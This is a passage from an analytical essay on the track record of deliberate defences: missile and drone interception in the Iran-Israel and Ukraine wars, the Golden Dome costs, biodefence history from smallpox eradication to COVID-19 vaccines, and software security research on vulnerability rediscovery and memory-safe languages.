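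In June 2025 Iran fired 525 ballistic missiles, according to *Summary of Iran-Israel War on the Israeli Front* by the Alma Research and Education Center, an Israeli research group. Alma reports an interception rate of 86% and 50 to 60 hits on the Israeli home front, eight of which killed civilians. Israel intercepted 982 of the more than 1,000 drones that Iran launched, and only one hit the home front.

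The Israeli military acknowledged that its missile interception rate fell from 90–95% early in the June war to about 86% overall, according to Newser's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. Iran had switched from large night attacks to smaller daytime waves, fired from more places at widely separated cities. Israel's need to save interceptors may also have contributed.

The figures for the longer war that began in February 2026 are harder to reconcile. On 22 March an Israeli military spokesman claimed that Israel had intercepted about 92% of more than 400 missiles (Arab News, *Iran has fired 400 missiles at Israel, 92 percent intercepted*, 2026). In April, Israel Hayom's *Israel reveals numbers behind Operation Roaring Lion* (2026) gave the military's totals for the 40 days of fighting as about 550 missiles and 90 impacts. If both counts used the same definitions, about 32 missiles had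 got through by 22 March, and about 58 of the next 150, or nearly 40%, got through after that.

The two counts probably measured different things, though a collapse on that scale is possible. Of the 90 impacts, 64 involved cluster missiles, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Heavy missiles caused major impacts at only five sites. This Is Beirut also puts the number of missiles fired at Israel at about 650.

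These results also depended on offence. Israel bombed Iran's launchers, which made interception much easier. The Israeli military claims in *Operation Roaring Lion* (2026) to have neutralised 60% of them. Israel Hayom reports that Iran had prepared several barrages of dozens of missiles a day, but that its fire settled at about ten missiles a day.

### Running out of interceptors

The United States fired 198 THAAD interceptors while helping to defend Israel and the Gulf states in the first 16 days of the 2026 war, according to estimates by the Payne Institute, an American research centre, reported in March by Small Wars Journal (2026). The interceptors cost about $3 billion and equalled about two years of production at the existing rate of about 96 a year. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, plans to raise the rate to 400 a year.

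Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated in July that 234 to 278 of the pre-war stock of 452 THAAD interceptors remained, Stars and Stripes (2026) reported. They put the remaining stock of Patriots, a shorter-range interceptor, at 759 to 827, about a third of the pre-war number. These estimates are rough; in April, according to Responsible Statecraft, CSIS had put the pre-war THAAD stock at only 360 and thought the military might have fired as many as 290.

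Some allies may have been in a worse position. The think tank JINSA, which favours close military ties between the United States and Israel, estimated early in the war that Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates had each used about 75% of their Patriot interceptors, and Bahrain 87%.

Iran also used up or lost much of its arsenal, but it still had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles in November, according to an American estimate reported by Lior Ben Ari (2026) on the Israeli news site ynet. With its July stocks of THAADs and Patriots, the United States could fire two interceptors at each of only about 500 to 550 missiles. Israel and the Gulf states have their own interceptors, and Iran may not have enough launchers to use its missiles quickly. But the United States also wants to keep interceptors for a possible war with China. Park warns in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*,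 a CSIS analysis, that commanders may have to take more risks when deciding what to intercept.

A defence can therefore maintain a high interception rate while its stock of interceptors shrinks. Park judges the air defence campaign largely successful because the Iranian attacks that got through did not reduce allied operations, although they caused casualties and extensive damage to bases. Whether a similar campaign could last a year depends more on how quickly interceptors can be manufactured than on how accurate they are.

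### Ukraine and the cheap interceptor

Ukraine has faced attacks on a much larger scale, and it cannot bomb Russian launch sites as freely as Israel bombed Iran's. Ukraine's air force counted about 54,000 long-range drones launched by Russia in 2025, roughly five times as many as in 2024. Most were Shaheds, an Iranian design that Russia now builds itself, or cheap decoys meant to draw fire.

On the night of 6–7 September 2025, Russia launched 810 drones and 13 missiles at Ukraine. Ukraine's air force said it stopped 747 of the drones, or 92%, but only four of the missiles. That left 63 drones, more than four times the 15 that would get past an 85% defence in a raid of 100. Ukraine's totals include decoys and drones that jamming sent off course, so they do not show how many warheads its weapons destroyed.

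Ballistic missiles were harder to stop. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that Ukraine's interception rate against them had fallen from 37% in August to 6% in September, based on air force data compiled by the Centre for Information Resilience, a British research group. Russia had apparently modified its missiles to dive steeply or swerve near the end of their flight. Interception rates also depend on the supply of interceptors. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* compares the high rates that Kuwait and the Emirates reported in 2026 with those Ukraine achieves when it has enough interceptors.

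Ukraine found a way to shoot down Russian attack drones for less than the drones cost. A Patriot interceptor costs around $4 million and a Shahed drone perhaps $20,000 to $50,000, so the interceptor costs roughly 80 to 200 times as much as its target. Trucks with machine guns were much cheaper, but Russia began flying its drones above the guns' range. In 2025 Ukrainian companies started mass-producing small, fast drones that chase a Shahed and ram it or explode beside it. Their makers quote prices of a few thousand dollars.

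If an interceptor drone costs $3,000 and a Shahed $35,000, the defender can lose eleven interceptors for each Shahed destroyed and still spend less than the attacker. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said that interceptor drones flew about 6,300 missions in February 2026 and destroyed more than 1,500 Russian drones. That is about four missions, or at most $13,000 in interceptors, for each drone destroyed, which is about 0.4 times the price of a Shahed. The calculation leaves out the cost of radars and crews, and some of the targets were reconnaissance drones rather than Shaheds.

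This is perhaps the clearest recent case of a deliberately accelerated defence that became cheaper than the attack. Ukraine had urgent demand, many competing manufacturers and daily evidence of what worked. Russia has responded with faster, jet-powered drones that many of the interceptors cannot catch, so the advantage may not last. Interceptor drones also cannot stop ballistic missiles.

### Golden Dome

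In January 2025 President Trump ordered a shield for the whole United States against missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. He later said the shield, which he named Golden Dome, would cost $175 billion and take about three years. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, now puts the cost at $185 billion. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that a system broadly matching the president's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

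The two figures cover different periods and probably different systems, because the Pentagon has not published its design and CBO had to create its own. The largest component of CBO's design is a fleet of 7,800 interceptors in low orbit, which would destroy missiles in the three to five minutes after launch. Satellites at that height cannot stay over one place, so almost all the interceptors would be out of range at any moment. They would also fall out of orbit after about five years, so keeping 7,800 in place for 20 years would take roughly 30,000.

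This fleet would cost $743 billion and could engage ten missiles at once. If costs rise in proportion, preparing for an eleventh would add about $74 billion. Even if a rival spent $200 million on that extra missile, the cost-exchange ratio would be about 370, far from meeting Nitze's condition. The number of satellites required is also uncertain. *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an American Physical Society panel that thought 1,600 or more might be necessary for each modern solid-fuel missile, about twice CBO's figure.

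CBO's design also includes ground-based interceptors, but CBO concluded, as quoted by TWZ, that Russia or China could overwhelm the whole system with the nuclear forces they already have. Guetlein has since described a narrower aim. He said in September that the priority was to stop attacks by "rogue" states and surprise strikes on US leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). A first stage, due in 2028, would connect existing defences, and a second, due in 2035, would add new technologies. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for space-based interceptors, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027.

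Congress provided about $24 billion for Golden Dome in 2025, and the programme office says it has committed all of that money. Later funding is uncertain. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that in November Senate appropriators criticised the Pentagon for requesting $17.1 billion through a one-time spending bill and only $398 million through the regular budget. They proposed adding $9.4 billion to the regular budget and demanded an independent cost estimate. *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reports that at a hearing in September Senator Angus King said nationwide coverage appeared to be "not in the cards" and asked who would be protected.

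## The record of biodefence programmes

Biodefence means protection against both natural epidemics and deliberate attacks. Many of the same tools serve both purposes, especially medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests). Natural outbreaks are frequent enough for researchers to see which defences work, but deliberate attacks are so rare that hardly any countermeasure bought for use against them has been tested in one. Attackers can also find out which vaccines exist and look for a pathogen that none of them covers.

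### Smallpox eradication

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century alone, according to Channels TV's *How We Eradicated Smallpox* (2020). Edward Jenner announced a working vaccine in 1798, but the disease survived for almost another 180 years. The vaccine often failed in hot climates, and many governments could not deliver it. In 1959 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed to a Soviet proposal to eradicate the disease, but they provided very little money. According to the Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox*, WHO spent about $0.5 million a year on eradication in the early 1960s, while vaccinating everyone in the affected regions would have cost about $98 million.

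Early campaigns also measured progress by vaccinations given, which was a poor guide to how many people were protected. Some Indian districts reported 90% coverage, but vaccinators filled their quotas by revaccinating the same schoolchildren and missed children who did not attend school. Health services reported perhaps one case in a hundred, so nobody knew where the disease was spreading.

In January 1967, WHO began an intensified smallpox eradication programme. The disease was still infecting 10 to 15 million people a year and killing 1.5 to 2 million. The programme continued mass vaccination but relied increasingly on surveillance and containment. Teams searched villages and markets for cases, isolated the patients and vaccinated the people around them. The method suited smallpox because patients became infectious only once they were ill, and the rash made them easy to find. Smallpox also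 spread more slowly than most experts had believed, which gave the teams time to act.

Two simple tools helped eradicate smallpox. Freeze-dried vaccine did not need refrigeration, and a new two-pronged needle cost half a cent, let each vial vaccinate four times as many people and took 15 minutes to learn to use. The last natural outbreak occurred in Somalia in October 1977.

The programme cost about $298 million from 1967 to 1979, and the affected countries paid two-thirds of it. *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of the official history of the campaign, estimates that smallpox had been costing the world more than $1.35 billion a year. Even countries without the disease had to keep vaccinating. In 1968 the United States spent $92.8 million on vaccinations, and complications from them killed nine people.

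At the 1967 death rate, smallpox would have killed at least 1.5 million people a year, so after one year without the disease, the programme had cost at most about $200 per death prevented. It has probably prevented tens of millions of deaths since then, but a more precise estimate is difficult because several countries were already close to stopping the disease before 1967.

The eradication of smallpox is the clearest success for deliberate defence among the cases so far. Governments set out to eliminate the disease, deaths fell to zero, and the gain has lasted for almost fifty years. But smallpox was an unusually easy target. It had no animal host and no long-term carriers, and the vaccine gave lasting protection. *Lessons and Benefits* calls this combination unique among human infections. Polio, by contrast, paralyses only about one in 200 infected people, so it can spread widely before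 anyone notices. The global campaign against polio began in 1988 and has still not finished.

Even the smallpox campaign came close to failing. WHO's member states barely approved its 1967 budget, and the campaign's success remained in doubt until the final months.

### A population without immunity

Once smallpox was gone, vaccination had a small risk and no apparent benefit. The United States ended routine vaccination in 1972, and other countries had followed by the mid-1980s. Roughly two-thirds of people alive today were born after that. The Center for Global Development reports that vaccination prevents infection for at least a decade and may give some protection after thirty years, so many older people have probably lost much of their protection.

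Officially, two laboratories still hold the smallpox virus, one in the United States and one in Russia. If it escaped or someone released it, the population would be far more vulnerable than it was in 1967. Nielsen mentions reports of invaders who deliberately infected native populations with smallpox and relied on their own immunity for protection. An attacker who immunised his own side first would have the same advantage.

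Eradication therefore ended the natural disease but made the virus more dangerous as a weapon. It was still clearly worthwhile, because smallpox was killing over a million people every year and a deliberate release may never happen. But it left a permanent cost, because the United States now stores enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population and has to replace it as it ages.

### The 2001 anthrax letters

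In September and October 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill, according to the Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010). The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) reports that about 32,000 people began taking preventive antibiotics. One contaminated mail centre stayed closed for more than two years and another for more than three.

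The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, sent the 2001 anthrax letters and acted alone. Its genetic tests traced the spores to a flask in his care. Investigators also pointed to his unusual hours in the laboratory before each mailing and to a possible motive, since his life's work seemed likely to fail without some unexpected event. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial.

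The scientific evidence was weaker than the FBI's conclusion suggests. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports the findings of a committee of scientists that reviewed the evidence at the FBI's request. The genetic similarities were consistent with the FBI's account, but investigators had not fully explored other explanations, such as the same mutations arising independently. The committee did not consider whether Ivins was guilty.

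*Anthrax* (2014), a report by GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, added that the FBI had not measured the uncertainty in its genetic evidence. GAO took no position on the FBI's conclusion either. The Justice Department stood by the conclusion and said the genetic evidence had provided a critical lead.

If the FBI is right, a US biodefence programme supplied both the material and the skill for the deadliest biological attack in American history. Research on countermeasures often requires dangerous organisms and people who know how to handle them. The expansion of biodefence after 2001 increased the number of both.

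### Project BioShield

The anthrax letters, which arrived within weeks of the September 11 attacks, led to a large increase in US biodefence spending. Biodefence research at the National Institutes of Health received around $50 million in 2001. According to GAO, the president's 2006 budget included $1.8 billion for it.

Research alone does not produce a stockpile. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield* (2010), drug companies saw little reason to spend millions on treatments for diseases that almost nobody catches. In 2004 Congress therefore created Project BioShield, with $5.6 billion to buy countermeasures over ten years. The government would promise to buy a product in order to persuade companies to develop it.

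Under the first contract, the government promised VaxGen, a small Californian company, $877 million for a new anthrax vaccine, according to CIDRAP's *GAO critiques anthrax vaccine procurement, management*. The government cancelled the contract in December 2006 after VaxGen missed an important deadline. GAO found that officials had awarded the contract when the vaccine was at a very early stage, that VaxGen had accepted unrealistic terms, and that the two sides had not settled what the vaccine would have to achieve. VaxGen would also receive most of the money only on delivery, so it could run out of cash before then. Congress responded by creating BARDA, an agency that could pay for development before delivery.

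The older anthrax vaccine in the national stockpile was due to start expiring in 2008. GAO reported that officials planned to use three expired lots in an emergency.

BioShield did better later. Its purchases included anthrax antitoxins, a botulism treatment, a safer smallpox vaccine and the smallpox drug tecovirimat. Nobody has needed most of them, so it is hard to know how well they would work. Regulators approved tecovirimat on the basis of animal studies and safety tests in healthy people, because there were no smallpox patients to treat.

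An outbreak of mpox, a milder relative of smallpox, provided a partial test of smallpox countermeasures in 2022. American studies found that two doses of the smallpox vaccine reduced the risk of mpox by between 66% and 89%. But the United States had let more than 20 million doses expire and had only about 2,400 ready to use when the outbreak began. In two randomised trials, the antiviral tecovirimat did not help mpox patients recover faster. It may still work against smallpox, but the result shows that success in animal studies does not guarantee that a drug will work in people.

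The stockpile's priorities also left it short of masks. The *New York Times* reported in 2021 that anthrax vaccine had taken up nearly half of the stockpile's annual budget for much of the 2010s. The stockpile had given out about 85 million N95 masks, which filter fine particles, during the 2009 flu pandemic and had never fully replaced them. When COVID-19 arrived, it held around 12 million, and officials thought the country might need 3.5 billion in a year.

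### The Soviet programme

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. Zilinskas recounts in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016) that Soviet leaders decided at about the same time to build a new programme based on genetic engineering. The Soviet Union nevertheless signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons.

A year later the Soviet Union founded Biopreparat, a civilian organisation that made medicines and vaccines and served as a cover for weapons research. It had about forty sites, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat*, and its staff were split roughly evenly between work on new weapons and work on cures. This mix shows how hard it can be to tell a defensive programme from an offensive one, since a foreign observer who saw only the vaccine work would have had no reason to object.

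Foreign governments knew little about the programme for most of its existence. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of a 2012 book by Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg, describes American intelligence on the programme in the 1970s as meagre and often of dubious value. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had broken the convention, but Russian officials have since gone back to denying it.

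In the late 1960s the US government spread false hints that it had a secret weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this a "horrendous mistake" because it may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans never really stopped their weapons programme.

The case supports Bostrom's doubts about bans, at least where nobody can check compliance. The convention has no inspectors, and the US State Department still holds that Russia, China and North Korea are in breach of it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*. But the ban may have discouraged other countries from starting programmes, and without it there might have been several the size of the Soviet one.

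### COVID-19 vaccines

Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, less than 11 months later. The previous record for a new vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s.

Almost all of the 11 months went on testing and manufacturing the vaccine rather than inventing it. The American company Moderna settled the design of its own vaccine by 13 January and gave it to the first volunteer on 16 March. It began its main trial, with about 30,000 people, in late July and had results in November.

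Governments shortened these stages mainly by taking financial risks. Operation Warp Speed, the American programme, paid companies to build factories and make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. It also backed several designs in case some failed, and some did. The companies overlapped stages of testing that they would normally run one after another. They also benefited from years of research on related coronaviruses and on mRNA, the genetic material that these two vaccines use to make the body produce a viral protein. A vaccine against a virus from a less familiar family might have taken much longer. Researchers have worked on an HIV vaccine for about forty years without success.

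Estimates of how many deaths COVID-19 vaccines prevented differ widely. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) estimates 19.8 million in one year. *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination During 2020–2024* (Ioannidis et al., 2025) estimates 2.5 million over almost four years.

| | Watson and colleagues | Ioannidis and colleagues |
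|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2020 to December 2021 | December 2020 to October 2024 |
| Method | Simulates the epidemic with and without vaccines | Multiplies people vaccinated by their estimated risk of death and the vaccine's effect |
| Protection of unvaccinated people | Included | Left out |
| Deaths prevented | 19.8 million | 2.5 million |
| Stated range | 19.1 to 20.4 million | 1.4 to 4.0 million |

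Fairly modest disagreements can produce a gap like this because the assumptions are multiplied together. Suppose a billion older people get vaccinated and 60% of them would otherwise have caught the virus. Vaccination would save 10.8 million people if the disease kills 2% of those infected and the vaccine prevents 90% of deaths, but only 3.6 million if those figures are 1% and 60%.

Watson and colleagues probably overestimate the vaccines' benefit, because their simulation of a world without vaccines assumes people would not have become more cautious as deaths rose. Ioannidis and colleagues probably underestimate it, because they leave out the infections that vaccinated people did not pass on. Neither study's stated range includes the other's estimate, so both ranges understate the real uncertainty. Even the lower estimate would make the development of these vaccines one of the most valuable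 cases of deliberate acceleration on record.

The vaccines still came too late for many people. Countries had reported about 1.5 million COVID-19 deaths by the time Britain began vaccinating on 8 December 2020, and WHO later estimated that the pandemic caused about 4.5 million deaths that year. *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley et al., 2024) estimates that a vaccine available within 100 days could have saved another 8.3 million people by the end of 2021. Its model resembles Watson and colleagues', so this figure may be too high as well.

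### American funding since the pandemic

The US government has since withdrawn much of its support for mRNA, the technology behind the fastest vaccines. In January 2025 it promised Moderna about $590 million to develop mRNA vaccines against pandemic flu, and in May, under a new administration, it cancelled the award. In August the health department began to wind down 22 mRNA projects worth almost $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that the vaccines did not protect effectively against infections such as COVID-19 and flu. The COVID-19 vaccines did become much less effective at preventing infection as the virus evolved, but their protection against death, which the estimates above concern, declined less.

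The department still funds work on pandemic vaccines. In May 2025 it announced a $500 million project based on an older method that uses whole killed viruses. In December 2025 CEPI, an international foundation that funds vaccines against epidemics, agreed to give Moderna up to $54 million, less than a tenth of the cancelled award, for a large trial of its pandemic flu vaccine.

In January 2026 Moderna's chief executive said the company did not plan to start new late-stage vaccine trials for infectious diseases, because it could not earn back the cost without the American market. The United States also left WHO that month. The law behind much of the country's preparedness work had partly lapsed in 2023, and Congress dropped a planned renewal in December 2024.

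Project BioShield and Operation Warp Speed relied on companies believing that the government would pay. Cancelled contracts weaken that belief, and a later government may have to offer more to restore it.

### Defences against many pathogens at once

A vaccine that protects people very well against one disease can do nothing against another, which is a serious weakness when an attacker can choose the pathogen. Part of the Soviet programme aimed to get around existing tests and treatments. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, a defender who relies on vaccines against particular diseases can't reach saturation, because there is no end to the possible threats. Cleaner air, protective equipment and broad monitoring can work against many pathogens, including ones not yet identified.

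**Indoor air.** Buildings can remove airborne germs by bringing in outdoor air, filtering the air they have or treating it with ultraviolet light. Engineers often estimate the benefit with the Wells–Riley equation, which gives the chance of catching an infection in a shared room as

P = 1 − e^(−k/Q)

Here Q is the rate at which clean air enters, and k combines how much infectious material people breathe out, how fast others breathe and how long they stay.

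| Chance of infection with existing air | With twice as much clean air | With five times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 4% |
| 50% | 29% | 13% |
| 95% | 78% | 45% |

Cleaner air therefore prevents the smallest share of infections where exposure is heaviest. But it can end an epidemic without preventing every infection. If each patient infects 1.5 others on average, half of them in buildings where cleaner air prevents 70% of infections, the average falls to just under one and the outbreak shrinks.

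Evidence that cleaner indoor air reduces infections in real buildings is promising but thin. A study of more than 10,000 Italian classrooms found about 80% fewer COVID-19 infections where mechanical ventilation was strongest. But only 316 of the classrooms had mechanical ventilation, and schools that installed it may have differed in other ways. Randomised trials are less encouraging. A trial of ultraviolet lamps in Australian care homes, published in 2025, found no significant reduction in respiratory infections on its main measure, but a modest reduction on a secondary measure. The lamps were in shared areas, so residents could still infect each other elsewhere.

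**Protective equipment.** A well-fitted N95 mask filters out at least 95% of test particles, but public health campaigns achieve much less because many people wear masks badly or not at all. In a trial covering 600 Bangladeshi villages, free masks and encouragement raised proper mask-wearing from 13% to 42% and reduced confirmed symptomatic COVID-19 by about 9%. A 2023 review of trials by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, was inconclusive about whether promoting masks slows the spread of respiratory viruses. These trials mostly tested advice and ordinary masks during familiar epidemics, so they are weaker evidence about essential workers with good respirators and a strong reason to wear them, the case that matters most in a severe attack.

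**Wastewater monitoring.** Infected people shed many viruses into sewage, sometimes before they see a doctor. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage, and health officials offered extra vaccine to children aged one to nine when there were no known cases of paralysis. The London test looked for a known virus. Researchers in Houston, who search sewage for thousands of viruses at once, found measles in samples from early January 2025, before the city confirmed its first cases of the year. Finding an entirely new virus is harder because it makes up a tiny share of the genetic material in sewage.

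In an outbreak that doubles every four days, an early warning that lets people act 12 days sooner means they face an eighth as many infections, but it doesn't help if nobody acts on it. The American administration's 2026 budget proposal would have cut the national wastewater programme from about $125 million a year to $25 million.

General defences such as air filters and masks have a practical advantage over stockpiled antidotes because researchers can test them against colds and flu every winter, without waiting for an attack. Those that work also protect people from these illnesses in the meantime.

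### Why few attacks prove little

Tabarrok finds it somewhat reassuring that biological attacks have stayed rare while biotechnology has become much cheaper. Attacks were just as rare before 2001, when the United States had far fewer countermeasures, so the billions that governments have spent on defence may not explain why they are rare.

The few known attempts suggest other reasons. In 1984 a religious group in Oregon gave 751 people food poisoning in a plot to influence a local election, and nobody died. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese sect with trained scientists, tried for years to use biological weapons in the 1990s, but failed to kill anyone with them and turned to nerve gas. Japan had no special defence in place, so the sect failed because of its own mistakes. The Soviet Union had the skill but never used its biological weapons in war, perhaps because it feared retaliation or saw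 no advantage.

A short record also can't show whether a defence works. Suppose that without any defence, a mass-casualty attack would happen once every 50 years on average. The chance of seeing none in 25 years would be about 61%. If defences halved the risk, the chance would be 78%. Twenty-five years without an attack is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely with the defences as without them, which is weak evidence that they work.

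If technical difficulty has been the main protection against biological weapons, that protection could disappear even if the defences stay the same. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. Trials of AI assistance in biology, and tests of whether DNA suppliers catch dangerous orders, can measure how much of the difficulty remains.

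## The record of software security before AI agents

Biological attacks are rare, but criminals and spies attack computers every day, so there is far more evidence about which computer defences work. Software makers have mainly tried either to find and fix flaws one at a time or to change how they build software so that a whole class of flaws can no longer occur. The second approach has the better record. Reported losses from cybercrime have kept rising anyway, largely because criminals can often deceive people without breaking software.

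### Finding and fixing flaws one at a time

Attackers can learn about a flaw from its fix, so *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (Rescorla, 2005) examined whether publishing fixes does more good than harm.

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that nobody else knows about. If she publishes it with a fix, a wave of attacks does damage C_pub. If she keeps quiet, there is no damage unless an attacker finds the same flaw, which happens with probability p. The attacker then uses it secretly, doing damage C_priv, until someone notices and the public wave follows anyway. Publishing reduces the expected damage only if

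p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If the public wave costs $10 million and the secret attacks cost $2 million, p must be above 83%.

Rescorla could not observe p, so he looked for signs that people were using up the supply of flaws. If the supply is small, reports of new flaws should become rarer as a program ages, and other people are likely to rediscover any given flaw. He examined four operating systems in a US government database, including Windows NT 4.0 (111 reported flaws) and Solaris 2.5.1 (106). None showed a clear decline in reports. He also grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and found a convincing decline only for 1999.

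These results could mean that there are so many flaws that finding some hardly reduces the number left, or that the number is falling too slowly for such poor data to show it. On the assumptions most favourable to flaw-finding, Rescorla estimated that finding half of the flaws would take about two and a half years. He concluded only that the evidence did not justify the effort of finding flaws, and suggested putting some of that effort into installing fixes faster, which would reduce C_pub.

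A year later, in *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter found the decline that Rescorla had not found. They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long prioritized security, and traced each of 140 flaws back through the source code to the version that introduced it. Of these, 87 were already present when the seven-and-a-half-year study period began in 1998. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, they estimated that about two-thirds of all the flaws present at the start had been found by the end.

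Progress was slow even in this carefully maintained system. Half of the older flaws that people eventually reported had survived for more than two and a half years. Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were searching, so reports may have fallen partly because researchers lost interest. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) makes this a serious possibility, since it concluded from a decade of data that factors outside the software affect the rate of discovery much more than the software's quality does.

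*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, a longer study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, also supports the decline. It followed OpenBSD until 2020 and the Firefox browser from 2011 to 2020, and found that both became more secure, but that developers were not necessarily writing safer code over time. If they weren't, most of the improvement came from fixing old mistakes, which developers have to keep doing as long as they add code.

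### What a low rediscovery rate means for defenders

The best direct evidence on rediscovery comes from attackers' stockpiles. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, uses data on more than 200 zero-day vulnerabilities that a private group turned into working attacks between 2002 and 2016.

| Period | Share of the stockpile that others found and disclosed |
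|---|---|
| 90 days (median) | 0.9% |
| One year (median) | 5.8% |
| All 14 years | 40% |

The flaws had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years after the group discovered them, but a quarter became public within about 18 months and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

These figures come from one group, whose flaws may be unusual. Logan Brown of Exodus, which sells such attacks, told Motherboard that in his experience the average was closer to one year (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*). The study also counted only flaws that became public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of government stockpiles worry more about rival spies, who would keep a rediscovered flaw secret.

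If attackers rediscover flaws at RAND's one-year rate, publishing a flaw is the better choice under Rescorla's formula only when secret attacks do at least 16 times as much damage as the wave of attacks that follows publication. At the 14-year rate, they need to do only one and a half times as much. The case for publishing is therefore much stronger for software that people will use for decades, as long as they install the fix.

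A low rediscovery rate also limits what defenders gain from searching at random. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and an attacker knows 20 of them but needs only one. Defenders who find and fix 100 flaws at random will remove about two of the attacker's 20. Even if they fix 950, he will still have about one. A program with most of its flaws unfixed is on the early part of the curve in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, far from saturation.

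Ablon and Bogart suggest that low overlap may mean either that flaws are plentiful or that they are very hard to find. An attacker who loses a flaw can soon replace it if flaws are plentiful. Replacing it is harder if they are scarce, but then defenders are also unlikely to find the same flaws as the attacker. The group typically took only 22 days to build a working attack after someone found a usable flaw.

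Defenders can do much better than a random search by studying attacks as they happen, because any flaw used in an attack is one that an attacker knows. They can also design systems so that a break-in does less damage, as RAND recommends.

Fixes do eventually make a flaw less useful to attackers. An advisory from security agencies, quoted in Schneier's *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (2024), reports that attackers have the most success with a flaw in the two years after its disclosure, and less as people patch or replace their systems. Since Rescorla made his argument, automatic updates have also weakened it in the case of phones and browsers. They have helped much less with industrial equipment. *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, by Tierney, Wilson and colleagues, found that minor updates arrived every 20 days on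 average for mobile phones, but every 178 days for industrial control systems.

### Removing a class of flaws

Memory-safety flaws are the most important class. In C and C++, the languages behind most operating systems and browsers, programmers have to manage the computer's memory themselves. If a program reserves space for a name of 100 characters but never checks the length, an attacker can send 300, and the extra characters overwrite whatever comes next in memory. If that includes the address of the next instruction, the attacker can make the computer run his own code. Another common mistake is to keep using memory after releasing it for other uses. Languages such as Rust prevent nearly all of these mistakes by rejecting unsafe code before it runs, or by stopping the program when something goes wrong.

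Microsoft and Google's Chrome team have each attributed about 70% of their serious security flaws to memory-safety errors. Around 2019, Google began shifting new Android development to memory-safe languages while leaving most of the old code in place. Its security team has published the results in posts including *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) and *Rust in Android* (2025). The last column of the table below is calculated from the other two.

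| Year | Memory-safety flaws in Android | Share of all Android flaws | Other flaws (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% | 70 |
| 2022 | 85 | 35% | 160 |
| 2024 (projected from September) | 36 | 24% | 115 |
| 2025 | Not given | Under 20% | Not given |

The number of memory-safety flaws in Android fell by more than 80% in five years. That number is better evidence of progress than their share of all flaws, which can fall just because other flaws rise, as they did until 2022. Researchers may have turned to other flaws as memory flaws became scarce. Users still benefited, because memory flaws tend to be more dangerous. In 2022 they made up about a third of Android's flaws but 86% of the critical ones.

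Changing only the new code had such a large effect because people gradually find and fix the flaws in old code, so most of the remaining flaws are in recent code. Google estimates that code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer flaws per line after five years than when it was new.

Suppose programmers add 100 memory flaws a year, and people find a third of the existing ones each year. The number of existing flaws settles at 300, and people find 100 of them a year. If programmers then stop adding memory flaws, people find 67 the next year, then 44, 30, 20 and 13 in the years after. The number found each year falls by 87% in five years, even though nobody has rewritten any old code.

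The speed of this decline depends on how quickly people find old flaws. It would have been slower in OpenBSD, where most of the flaws that Ozment and Schechter counted were in code from before the study period. The decline also requires someone to keep fixing the old code, so the two strategies work best together.

By 2025 Android contained about five million lines of Rust. Google had found one potential memory-safety flaw in that code and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million historically in Android's C and C++. The Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to search it. But even if they found another 50 flaws, the density would be about a hundredth of the old figure.

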